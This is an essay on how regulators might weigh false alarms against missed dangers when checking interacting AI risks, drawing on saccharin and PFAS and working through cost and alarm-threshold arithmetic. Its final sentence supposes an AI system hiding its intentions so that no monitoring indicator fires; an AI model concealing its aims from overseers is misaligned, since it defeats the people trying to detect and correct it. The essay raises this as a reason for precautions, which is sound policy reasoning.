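Regulators who look for dangerous combinations will restrict some that are harmless and overlook some that aren't. Chemical regulation offers an example of each mistake. In 1977 American officials tried to ban the sweetener saccharin because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Congress blocked the ban but required a warning label. The label was dropped in 2000, after scientists had concluded that the rats' tumours came from a process that doesn't occur in people. Regulators overlooked the danger of PFAS, which are now in the blood of nearly everyone. That mistake did far more harm than the false alarm over saccharin, but two examples aren't enough to conclude that missed dangers always do more harm than false alarms.

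Suppose 400 pairs of AI risks need checking and 5% of them, or 20, interact dangerously. A check that finds 80% of the dangerous pairs and wrongly flags 10% of the others would raise 16 correct alarms and 38 false ones, so about 70% of its alarms would be false. The starting numbers are invented, except for the 5%, which comes from chemical mixtures. The true share for AI could be very different.

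Whether the check is worthwhile depends on how much risk each real interaction adds. Suppose each precaution costs $1 billion, and each real interaction adds 1 percentage point to the chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The 54 precautions cost $54 billion and prevent an expected loss of $160 billion, so they are worth their cost even though most were unnecessary. The four interactions that the check missed leave an expected loss of $40 billion. But if each interaction adds only 0.1 percentage points, the precautions prevent an expected loss of $16 billion and aren't worth their cost.

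Human extinction would be so large a loss that this kind of calculation can seem to justify any precaution against any imaginable interaction. A government can't pay for all of these precautions, so it has to rank them. It shouldn't rank a precaution based on a tiny, made-up probability above one based on a larger probability with some evidence behind it.

False alarms can also do harm that doesn't appear in the budget. Delaying a medical system that works may cause deaths, and officials who hear too many warnings stop listening. Suppose a central office follows 20 independent indicators, each of which gives a false alarm in 5% of months. At least one will give a false alarm in 64% of months. If the office acts only when at least four give alarms in the same month, it will act on false alarms in under 2% of months, but it may react too late to a real crisis that begins in one sector.

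A modest response to early signs reduces both kinds of mistake. One raised indicator could lead to a phone call between two agencies, and four could lead to a temporary limit on the system involved. The limit should expire unless new evidence supports it, so that a false alarm doesn't last for decades, as the warning on saccharin did. This approach suits dangers that grow slowly enough for someone to notice them. An AI system hiding its intentions might not raise any of the indicators, so precautions against that would have to be in place before the first sign of trouble.
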